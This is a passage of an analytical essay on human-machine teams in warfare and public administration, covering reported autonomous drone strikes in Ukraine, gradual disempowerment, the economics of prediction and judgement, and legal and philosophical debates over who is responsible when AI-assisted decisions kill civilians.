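The forecast depends on software staying ahead of robotics. If robots catch up, an army will have less reason to use people for the team's physical work. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, thinks that sensors, automated gun turrets and drones can already replace most front-line infantry, according to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*. He also said that drones cause about 95 per cent of Russian casualties at the front. Human pilots still steer most of these drones remotely,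 so the arrangement looks more like a centaur than a minotaur.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to civilian life in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They do not assume a war, or a machine that seizes power. Their premise is that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed them. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The argument then runs as follows:

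1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
2. Competition rewards the firms and governments that switch to it and penalises those that hold back.
3. Institutions then depend less on human work and consent, so people lose the leverage that came from being able to strike, leave or refuse an order.
4. Losses in one area weaken people in the others. Owners of automated firms, for example, can use their wealth to influence both public opinion and the rules on automation.

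A benefits office shows how this could happen without anyone intending harm. Caseworkers today can question an unfair rule, alert a journalist or apply the rule slowly. Once software handles every claim, a minister can change the rule overnight and no one inside the office will object. Claimants may still prefer the new system, because it pays them sooner and makes fewer mistakes. The office will have improved by every measure it keeps, even though the public has lost the unplanned check that caseworkers provided.

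States funded by oil revenue are a partial parallel, since a government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. But such governments still need people to run the oil industry and the police. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more complete replacement of people, which no country has experienced, so they argue more from incentives than from observation.

One objection is that societies can reserve roles for people even when machines would be cheaper. They keep juries and elections, for example, although there are faster ways to reach a decision. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such protections last only while people have the power to defend them, and that countries that keep them may have to compete with countries that do not. The strength of that answer depends on how much an institution loses by keeping people involved. An air-defence crew could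 lose its ship, while a benefits office might only make its decisions a few days later.

### Drones without a link

In 2026, reports from Ukraine described drones that had attacked with no link to an operator. Most of the evidence came from participants in the war, and some cases are easier to check independently than others.

The first report, which New Scientist published on 10 June, described a test held about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of Aero Center, the Ukrainian company that supplied the technology, and the Ukrainian news site Glavcom (2026) relays his account. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched an area and attacked whatever it recognised as a target. The operators had no video and could not intervene. People then flew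 other drones over the area and concluded that the test had killed a few Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck.

No video of the attack exists, so the deaths are inferred from what those later flights found. Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test, as HuffPost Greece (2026) notes, and he has a commercial interest in the technology. The date is also uncertain. He placed the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts it around mid-2024, a year after the main counteroffensive in that area. The article also treats the report as unconfirmed.

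Kokhanovskyy said the technology was never widely used because Ukraine's defence ministry bars full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. He added that officials were discussing a looser rule. Fedorov later said Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* in Tom's Hardware. No deaths from those tests had been reported by late August.

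The other side's case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported in August that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believed it had chosen its final target itself. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, sets out their reasons:

- The drones they examined carried cameras but no antenna for contact with an operator.
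- The one that killed the civilians flew in a group of about six, and none of the group sent radio signals.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The data were unencrypted, and included images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

On this account, an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and the software picked the aim point there, probably a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

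Reporters for the New York Times photographed the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the photographs were its own. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The interpretation of that drone's code also comes from Ukrainian investigators, who have an obvious interest in the finding, though the hardware is stronger evidence than Kokhanovskyy's recollection.

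If the account is right, a person chose to attack a petrol station, and the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The software did not select the victims, but machine autonomy and the person's decision both contributed to their deaths.

Neither episode shows a war moving too fast for people. A drone without a radio link gives the enemy nothing to jam, which may explain the design better than any need for quick decisions. Where the radio link works, Ukraine has kept a person in the process. Internetua (2026) reported that in June 2026 Fedorov announced an interceptor that automates 95 per cent of the work of shooting down an attack drone, but an operator still selects the target with a click. But he told The Washington Post that once the first fully autonomous robots are in use, the shift to autonomy will be practically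 inevitable and irreversible, and that Ukraine should make it first and regulate afterwards, according to Prensa Libre, a Guatemalan newspaper that carried the interview.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, reach almost the opposite conclusion about who will matter. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they divide a decision into data, which describe the situation, prediction, which fills in what the data leave out, and judgement, which determines which outcomes matter and how much. They see today's AI as a technology for prediction. When one input to a process becomes easier to obtain, its complements become more valuable, much as cheap cars raised the value of roads. AI makes prediction easier to obtain, so it should raise the value of good data and sound judgement.

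Suppose software gives a probability *p* that a truck is a rocket launcher. Let *B* be the benefit of destroying a launcher and *C* the harm of striking a civilian truck. In a simplified calculation that leaves aside the legal duties that also apply, a strike is worthwhile only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, so *p* must exceed *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a commander considers the mistake nine times as bad as the success is good, the software's estimate, *p*, must exceed 90 per cent before she strikes. If she learns that families are fleeing along the same road and decides the mistake would be 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. With *p* at 95 per cent, she would strike in the first case and hold fire in the second, even though the prediction is the same. A better image-recognition program would improve *p*, but it could not determine what *C* ought to be.

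Goldfarb and Lindsay do not claim that people should make every decision. Their advice depends on the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgement:

| | Judgement is clear | Judgement is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| **Data are good** | Automate the decision | Let the machine predict and a person decide |
| **Data are poor** | Automation is tempting but premature | Leave the decision to people |

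A missile approaching a warship over open water belongs in the top left, because the crew know what they want and the radar picture is fairly clean. The Zaporizhzhia drone, as investigators describe it, looks like premature automation, because its designers had a definite list of targets but the software could not handle a building in the way.

Because data and judgement become so valuable, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to attack both, by feeding false information to sensors or causing disputes over aims. They therefore foresee uncertainty, organisational friction and chronic controversy rather than the quick, decisive machine battles that the hyperwar theorists predict.

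The theory that judgement gains value as a complement to machines holds only if judgement stays scarce, and nothing in economics rules out machines supplying it too. A program could infer a commander's priorities from her past choices and apply them to new cases. The values would still come from her, but perhaps only as a law comes from a legislator who left office long ago. Even if judgement does stay scarce, that may make a few senior people more important while leaving everyone else with less to decide.

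### Why command may resist automation

In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that machine learning and command use different kinds of reasoning. Machine learning is inductive, meaning it finds regularities in past examples and applies them to new ones. Command requires abduction, the search for the best explanation of incomplete and perhaps deceptive facts. Since one kind of reasoning cannot replace the other, they argue, more data and computing power will not make machine learning capable of command.

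In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and protocol required him to report an attack. In Rodriguez's retelling, which introduces an interview with Scharre, Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve more than five missiles, and guessed correctly that the system was faulty. He had to reach this judgment by considering what an enemy would be trying to achieve, because he could not have learned it from any archive of past nuclear attacks.

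The claim that software can never do the same is less certain. Hunter and Bowen had narrow machine learning in mind, and language models can now propose several explanations for an odd set of facts. A commander may not care whether this counts as true abduction if the explanations are good. Also, Petrov's story is famous because his hunch was right, and people tell fewer stories about officers whose hunches were wrong.

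James Johnson puts the human contribution earlier in the process. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), he argues that Boyd was mainly interested in "orientation", the mixture of culture, experience and new information that determines what a person notices, and that most readers have mistaken his loop for a theory about speed. On this reading, completing the loop faster doesn't help a machine with a poor orientation, because it will still reach the wrong answer.

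Johnson also doubts that armed forces can confine AI to small tactical decisions and keep people in charge of strategy. As machines analyse more of the information that people use to make judgements, prediction and judgement become harder to separate, and a minor automated action can have strategic consequences. He concludes that people need to be involved throughout the chain of command. His argument also supports the opposing view, because if tactical automation shapes the choices that reach generals, they can keep all their formal powers and still have little left to decide.

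Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, makes the case from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but argues that soldiers in a ruined street have to infer from context whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Yet his main example is a human error. In Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his platoon to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same place. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software might have flagged contradictions in the reports, so his story is better evidence for adding a machine adviser than for the reliability of human judgement.

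### Speed, data and the opponent

The singularity and hyperwar theorists have to assume that wars are decided in intervals too short for people to make decisions, and that a slower side cannot make up for lost time by choosing better. Their opponents have to assume that someone has time to judge, or that a judgement made in advance will still fit when the machine acts on it. The supervisory model of command, in which people set limits beforehand and return at the decision point, needs both of the opponents' assumptions to hold. Hyperwar theorists can reply that rivals will keep shortening the time people have at that point. Goldfarb and Lindsay would answer that few choices in war resemble missile defence, and that a force gains nothing by acting quickly on a wrong prediction.

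The camps disagree just as sharply about data quality. Forecasts that machines will lead depend on software performing well in unfamiliar situations. By Ramos's account, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others expect more data and computing power to fix present weaknesses. Years of filmed drone strikes in Ukraine give that hope some basis. Johnson replies that predictions get worse where data are sparse, as with nuclear war, or where an enemy has manipulated them. Defenders of human judgement, in turn, assume that people cope better than machines with the same bad information. Ramos's platoon did not, and automation bias can also lead people to adopt the machine's mistake.

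An arms race towards full automation needs a rival who gains from automating, since otherwise no one has to follow. Goldfarb and Lindsay picture a rival who studies the machine and corrupts its inputs. According to Tom's Hardware, defenders in Zaporizhzhia have already tried this by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and have also put up roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting.

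Russian engineers could respond by retraining the software on pictures of covered tanks, so people on both sides would be doing the adapting. A weapon that kept learning after deployment could adapt faster. It would also be harder to trust, as Ayeza Areej argues in the Homeland Security News Wire article, because testers can certify only the version they examined, and an enemy could feed the weapon misleading experience.

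## The view that commanders, officials and states already answer

One group of writers thinks that responsibility for the harm a human-machine team does, whichever partner comes to dominate it, already clearly lies with the commander who authorised the attack, the official who signed the decision, and the state that both of them serve. They accept that software is changing how people decide, but see no need for a new doctrine of responsibility. Governments mostly take the same view. US Directive 3000.09 and the 2019 guiding principles on autonomous weapons both keep responsibility with people, and so does a paper that China submitted to international weapons talks, as Filler points out.

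### Responsibility follows authority

Filler's chapter is the clearest recent statement of this position. His argument compares software with older ways of fighting:

1. Weapons have never had intentions. A cruise missile does not intend to destroy a building, so the intent has to come from the person who authorises the attack.
2. Commanders have always delegated the execution of their orders to subordinates, and have stayed responsible for the result.
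3. Giving part of the work to software is another delegation of the same kind.
4. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who have authority over the system. If nobody answers for a wrongful strike, an institution has brought that about by choice or neglect.

Because machines may act too fast for anyone to intervene, Filler places most of the commander's duty before the attack, in the rules of engagement, the limits on the system and the decision to use it. He also holds developers responsible for flaws and biases they could have foreseen, operators for their reading of the situation, and states for the laws and institutions around the system. He thinks this division makes blame clearer because each party answers for something within its power.

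Filler worries most that officers will use software to avoid feeling responsible. He calls this a "moral car wash", in which a decision to kill passes through so many confidence scores and checks that it looks like a technical result. To him, accepting a recommendation without questioning it is no different from ordering artillery fire on an unverified report. He also holds that a commander who chooses a cruder method must answer for the extra civilian deaths if a more precise AI system was available and would have prevented them.

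Filler treats a system's opacity as a reason to blame the person who fielded it, whereas critics say it means nobody can fairly answer for the system. Under the law of armed conflict, he argues, commanders are expected to foresee the effects of their weapons, so they may not use a system that nobody can reliably understand in the setting at hand. In his view, a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

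That test is demanding, because a colonel may need data that the manufacturer keeps secret and may be under orders to use the system by a deadline. Filler could reply that the fault then lies with whoever bought the system on those terms or gave the order. But he would then be conceding that gaps in accountability can exist, and disputing only where they come from. Their source may mean little to a victim's family, but it matters more for policy, since institutions can use better testing, training and lines of authority to close the gaps they create.

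Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are less strict about how much users must understand. They argue that people of good character and trained judgement can use an opaque system responsibly if they know a sufficient minimum about what it does. In their example, security software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a reviewer watches the video, sees no weapon and takes no further action. This case is easy because the video exposes the mistake. The reviewer's judgement would be less help if the video seemed to confirm the software's report.

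### Control over a risk

Philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap often argue by elimination. Suppose an autonomous drone bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The drone is not a moral agent, so it cannot be to blame. The commander who sent it did not control whom it attacked, so blaming him seems unfair. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) grants that responsibility requires control but argues that the commander had enough of it.

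On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if giving an order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and withholding the order would prevent it in all of them. Take a drone that patrols a large region with no radio link, under orders to attack legitimate targets. There are two ways to describe what follows:

- **Outcome A:** the drone flies its mission and bombs these particular soldiers.
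- **Outcome B:** the drone flies its mission and bombs some target or none.

The commander does not control A, because in a similar situation the drone might have picked another target or held fire. He does control B, which happens if and only if he gives the order. Since A is one way B can turn out, he controls the risk of A, though not A itself.

Three claims conflict: the commander does not control A, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for A. Some philosophers would resolve the conflict by adopting a weaker idea of control. Others drop the requirement of control and accept that people can be responsible for bad luck, or for whatever can be traced back to an earlier choice. Himmelreich gives up the third claim and says that, strictly speaking, the commander is responsible for taking the risk. To show that this is not an evasion, he imagines a killer with two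 captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

A commander, unlike the killer, may have good intentions, so Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue example. A climber will die without help, and the leader of the rescue team orders a dangerous attempt. The climber and a ranger on the team die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but still has to explain why the risk was worth taking, and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, and a person can be answerable without being blameworthy. Blame depends on further facts, such as what evidence the leader had and whether she was reckless.

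Himmelreich doubts that the commander can excuse himself by saying he did not foresee the drone's mistake. Everyone knows that neither people nor machines identify targets perfectly, and armed forces test new weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. This general knowledge is enough to make a commander answer for sending the drone, but it is weak foresight, since any order may go wrong. A commander who knew that the drone was poor at recognising white flags would have much more to answer for. Himmelreich leaves open when a commander is to blame, how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took, and what changes when an organisation makes the decision.

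In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that both sides of the debate wrongly assume one exists, since pessimists want to restrict or halt AI because of the gap and optimists want to bridge it. He sees responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technologies as they appear. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, also denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap. Tigard's argument only partly supports Filler, who insists that responsibility stays entirely with humans and fears that some of it will shift to machines. A practice flexible enough to include machines might allow that shift.

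Himmelreich wrote about weapons that choose their own targets. An officer who approves a recommended target has more control than the commander in Himmelreich's case, because she decides whether this particular attack goes ahead. But she may lack knowledge, which matters a great deal in criminal law.

### A truck carrying pipes

A hypothetical case shows how the existing law would apply. Software analysing drone video marks a truck as a rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 94 per cent, and recommends a strike. A major has eight minutes before the truck reaches a village. She watches the video, sees long tubes on the back, finds nothing on the list of protected sites and approves the strike. The truck belongs to a well-drilling crew, the tubes are pipes, and the strike kills four workers.

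Her colonel had brought the software into the unit six months earlier. The army had tested it on a coastal plain, and he moved it inland, where drilling crews are common. He and the major both believed it worked.

### Intent and honest mistake

The Rome Statute is the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes. Unless the Statute provides otherwise, Article 30 allows a conviction only if the accused acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends conduct if she means to engage in it. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it, or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". She has knowledge if she is aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

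The major meant to destroy the truck and knew that people would probably die. But the relevant war crime is intentionally attacking civilians, and she believed they were enemy soldiers. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence only if it negates the mental element of the crime, and hers does. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so even a careless belief can protect her if it was honest, although judges may doubt that she really held a very careless one.

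She also knew from the score that the software had a 6 per cent chance of being wrong. Being aware that something may happen is different from being aware that it will, so she still lacked the required knowledge.

The colonel's position is harder to defend if he authorises 200 strikes on the same basis. If the score is accurate, the errors are independent and nobody catches any of them, he should expect about 12 wrong strikes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94²⁰⁰, or more than 99.999 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that he was aware that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. His lawyers would reply that he meant every attack to hit a launcher, and that any long artillery campaign makes some mistakes almost certain. Their reply seems stronger, because expecting errors is different from choosing to aim at civilians.

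The major cannot defend herself simply by saying that she followed the software. Article 33 can excuse a person who obeyed an order from a government or a superior, if she had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Software is neither a government nor a superior, so its recommendation helps her only as evidence of what she believed. If she recognised the drilling rig and approved the strike anyway, expecting the score to protect her from blame, she could be guilty of a war crime whatever the software recommended.

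### Command responsibility

Article 28 makes commanders criminally liable for crimes that their forces commit. The prosecution has to prove every element:

| Element of Article 28 | The colonel's case |
|---|---|
| He was a military commander, or effectively acted as one | Met |
| He had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces concerned | Met for the major and her staff |
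| Those forces committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction | Not met: the major made an honest mistake, and software cannot commit a crime |
| He knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to | Not met: he could have learned that the software was weak inland, but that is not the same as learning of a crime |
| He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation | He could have kept the software on the coast, but there was no crime to prevent or refer |
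| The crime resulted from his failure to control his forces properly | Not met, for the same reason |

The case fails at the third element. The Court tries only human beings, and software has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense, so it is not a subordinate whose crimes a commander could have stopped. This limitation matters because "should have known" is one of the few standards in the Statute that punish something close to carelessness. The rule applies to a colonel who ignored a warning about faulty software only if a human subordinate has committed a crime, even though his conduct might seem to fit that standard very well.

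The colonel could be liable if the facts about the people were different. Suppose the major had twice approved strikes on trucks that she knew to be civilian, and reports on the colonel's desk made this plain. He could be guilty for failing to stop or report her, even if he never read the reports. The prosecution must prove more against a civilian superior, such as the head of an intelligence agency. It must show that the superior knew of the crimes, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and that the crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control. Leaving a report unread by oversight would probably not be enough.

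The colonel could also be guilty in his own right. The Statute covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent. If the colonel knew that the software marked almost every drilling truck as a launcher, and let the major rely on it without a warning, he would have the awareness that she lacked. Legal scholars have looked for other routes to responsibility. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discusses Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might fill the gap when an autonomous weapon goes wrong. The search suggests that the familiar doctrines need some adapting to fit such cases.

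### Precautions in attack

The law of armed conflict also sets a standard of care, which an officer can breach without committing a crime. Under Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, everyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods to minimise harm to civilians. They must refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

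Whether the major complied with Article 57 depends on what else she could have done in eight minutes. If a second drone was close enough to film the truck from the side, or an analyst who knew the region was on duty, her failure to ask for that help may breach the article even though she acted in good faith. If she used every means available, she met the standard, even though four civilians died. The Protocol also requires her to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It gives no figure for how much doubt is too much, so a score of 94 per cent does not settle whether she met that requirement.

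The colonel seems more open to blame, because he chose the method. Filler describes a system trained in cities that reliably flags certain behaviour as hostile. An army then uses it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary. Filler argues that the machine has not failed and that the fault lies with the person who relied on its certification without considering the new setting. Moving the software from the coast to drilling country is the same kind of error, and a short trial inland might have revealed it.

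A breach of Article 57 does not by itself make either officer a war criminal. The army can still discipline them or remove them from their posts, as the navy did with the captain who was asleep when her ship collided. The treaty does not bind every state. Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications as of June 2025, but the United States and Iran signed without ratifying, and Israel never signed. Many lawyers regard the main precautions as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty.

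### What the state owes

The Rome Statute does not affect the responsibility of states, which does not depend on a guilty individual. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaks one of its international obligations. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state at war answers for everything that members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations.

To hold the state responsible, the families of the drilling crew would not have to prove that the major or the colonel had a guilty mind. No one would have to work out how much of the error came from the training data, the move inland or the eight minutes of checking, because the state put the software into service and its own officers relied on it. State responsibility therefore suits joint decisions much better than criminal law does.

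Under the Protocol, a state still owes compensation only if it has broken a rule. If the army had tested the software inland and the major had checked everything she could, the state would probably have met its duty to take precautions. It might offer the families money as a gesture, but it would not owe them any. Even when a state has broken a rule, the families usually depend on their own government to press the claim. Any payment comes from taxpayers, so it may do little to change how the colonel chooses software.

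Civilian agencies are often easier to hold to account. A tribunal can restore a benefit without asking what the caseworker believed when she accepted the software's proposal, and some statutes bar an organisation from blaming the AI. The principle that "responsibility follows authority" therefore depends less on criminal law in a benefits office.

### The comparison with human error

Defenders of the existing law can accept all of these limits and reply that they apply equally to human error. If an analyst had watched the same video instead of the software, honestly mistaken the pipes for rocket tubes and reported a launcher, the major would still lack the intent for a war crime, the colonel would still have no criminal subordinate, and the state would owe compensation only if someone had neglected a feasible precaution. Soldiers have always made such mistakes. Ramos's platoon fired at the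 wrong place after several sources had agreed on it, with no AI involved. The law reserves its most severe penalties for people who meant to do wrong, and few people would want to imprison an officer for an honest and careful mistake.

Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap supports this reply, because it covers only cases where a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If the honest analyst would not be criminally responsible for the false report, there is no gap in criminal law when software makes the same error.

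The comparison works less well for carelessness. An analyst who glanced at the video for two seconds and reported a launcher would deserve blame, and the army could discipline her. If software made an equally crude error, Filler would look for a developer who used too few pictures of drilling rigs, or an officer who certified the software too quickly. That works if one of them was careless. But if each did a reasonable job and the error came from how their work combined, nobody is at fault in the way the analyst was.

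Software also repeats its mistakes. One analyst's confusion about pipes affects the cases on her desk, whereas a flaw in the software can affect every unit that uses the same version. This is worse for civilians, but once investigators have traced one strike to the confusion, a colonel who has their findings and keeps using the software unchanged can't claim he had no warning when it fails again.

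Logs would help establish what each person knew. They might show that the software had listed "drilling rig" as its second guess, and that the major spent forty seconds on the video when she had eight minutes. Or they might show that she used all the time she had, which could clear her. Such records can sharpen accountability, as Filler argues, if someone outside the unit can obtain and act on them.

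## The view that shared decisions leave nobody fairly answerable

Good records show what each person knew, but sometimes they show that nobody knew enough to deserve blame. Some philosophers expect this to happen often when people and machines decide together. They argue that a learning system can do harm that no one directed or foresaw, so punishing any one person would be unjust. Other critics add that institutions may punish someone anyway, usually the person closest to the machine.

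### How the gap arises

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals describe what they will do. The operator can therefore predict and control the machine, and accepts responsibility for the result by switching it on. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

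Machines that go on learning in use do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagined a lift system in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system has changed its own settings since installation. The failure is not an ordinary defect either, because such a system has to make errors to improve. Neural networks add a further difficulty, because engineers cannot read what a network has learned and can only test how it behaves.

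In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to a drone that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the drone's limits, and once it learns from experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow thinks the commander's position differs from that of an officer who orders artillery fire and accepts that some shells will stray, because a shell does not choose its target. The drone cannot be blamed either, because punishment has to make an offender suffer in a way that other people could pity. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare soldiers.

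Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control fully but are too immature to be blamed themselves.

Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or could have foreseen, the facts that mattered.
2. A learning system can act in ways that its makers cannot predict and its users do not direct.
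3. When such a system does harm, its makers and users may therefore all be blameless, provided none of them was careless.
4. Nobody can meaningfully punish the system, so it makes no sense to blame it.
5. Some harms therefore occur for which nobody deserves blame.
6. To fight justly, an army must be able to hold someone responsible for the people it kills.
7. It is therefore wrong to use weapons that typically cause deaths of this kind.

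Matthias stops at step 5. He thinks society cannot realistically give up learning machines and must find a way to deal with the gap in moral practice and law. Steps 6 and 7 are Sparrow's. He defends step 6 as the least respect an army owes its enemies, because killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. He adds that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. In his view, a weapon is unethical if it routinely leaves nobody responsible, though not if this happens only in isolated accidents.

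Himmelreich's reply disputes step 3, because the commander controls the risk of a wrongful attack even if he does not control the particular result. Matthias anticipated a similar reply and dismissed reliability statistics, such as 97 per cent of lifts running within 1 per cent of their best performance, because they do not guarantee against errors. They cannot rule out any single error, but a commander deciding whether to send the drone needs such statistics and can fairly answer for ignoring them. The remaining gap is blame for the particular deaths and for risks that careful testing did not reveal.

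Step 2 is weaker for software that stops learning before anyone uses it, because testers can examine the same version that soldiers or officials receive. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges step 4. But the grieving relatives Sparrow describes would gain little from a drone's punishment unless they believed it could suffer.

### When a person approves each decision

Sparrow accepted that requiring a person to approve every lethal decision would close the gap in the "short-to-medium term", but he expected armed forces to drop the requirement as combat became faster. Matthias doubted that people could check machines so closely. He gave the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist, and pointed out that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to verify every diagnosis.

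Sparrow also saw that the problem can survive human approval. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons that mark friend and foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the icons to do so. For decisions like this, the argument changes:

1. The person who approves has control, because refusing would stop the action.
2. She depends on the machine for facts that she cannot check in the time available.
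3. If she had no reason to doubt those facts, her mistake is excusable.
4. The people who built, tested and bought the machine were not careless either, and it still makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. Nobody therefore deserves blame, even though a person chose the action.

This version depends on people lacking knowledge rather than control, and it covers fewer cases. The caseworker is a better example of it than the major who approved the strike on the drilling truck. The major had a video and eight minutes, so she could check part of what the software reported, but the caseworker could not open the payroll record and could check nothing.

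Filler would answer that approving something you cannot check is itself a choice. This is convincing for a colonel who can refuse to field a system, but less so for a caseworker who would soon lose her job if she rejected every alert she could not verify. Her managers seem more to blame, because they withheld the record and set the pace of work. The responsibility gap returns only if they had good reasons for both. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* asks whether human operators can realistically remain more than "morally inert actioning devices".

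### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of four problems:

- There is a culpability gap when nobody deserves blame for a harm. An automated car crashes, for example, after its driver, its manufacturer, several software suppliers and a licensing agency have all played a part, and none of them could have predicted or prevented the crash.
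- There is a moral accountability gap when people cannot explain their own actions to each other. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from a program that she cannot interpret.
- There is a public accountability gap when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. In some US states, private contractors could not or would not disclose why their systems for allocating welfare benefits had made mistakes.
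- There is an active responsibility gap when people are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. Soldiers may know that they must use an AI weapon lawfully and still misuse it, because of poor training or pressure from their superiors.

Closing one of these gaps may leave the others open. If a benefits agency published its matching rules, the public could question it more easily, but its caseworkers would be no better able to stop a wrongful cut.

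Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Large organisations have long spread decisions among so many people that no individual is clearly to blame, which scholars call "the problem of many hands". Software adds to the problem by moving discretion from the caseworker who meets the claimant to programmers and data analysts whom the public never sees. Filler could accept much of this account, since it traces many of the gaps to how institutions organise their work.

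### Blame on the wrong person

People may blame someone even when nobody deserves it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. She argues that people can wrongly hold someone responsible who had little control over what the system did.

Her term comes from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human takes the blame. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that this protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator, by accident or by design.

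In the welfare example, the agency could announce that the caseworker had failed to review the claim properly, send her for retraining and keep the software. The claimant would have someone to blame, but the faulty matching would continue to produce errors. The caseworker's formal approval makes it easier to blame her, because it attaches her name to the decision. In an earlier version of her argument, summarised in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, Elish disputes the assurance that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. She argues that shared control is more complicated in practice, especially when people have to decide who is accountable.

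Defenders of existing practice can reply that some operators are careless, and that some jobs carry accountability without fault. The captain who slept through the collision had authority over her crew, so she was not a crumple zone, whereas a caseworker has no such authority over the software. It therefore seems reasonable to compare a person's power over the system with the penalty they face, which would protect only some operators.

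An article summarised by Adam Mickiewicz University, in Poland, argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how militaries actually assign responsibility and to the incentives their commanders face.

### Experiments on who gets the blame

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four online studies with 1,801 participants in total. Each participant read about a two-member team that processed bank loans, made up of a person and either an AI system or another employee. An audit then found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not show which member had caused it.

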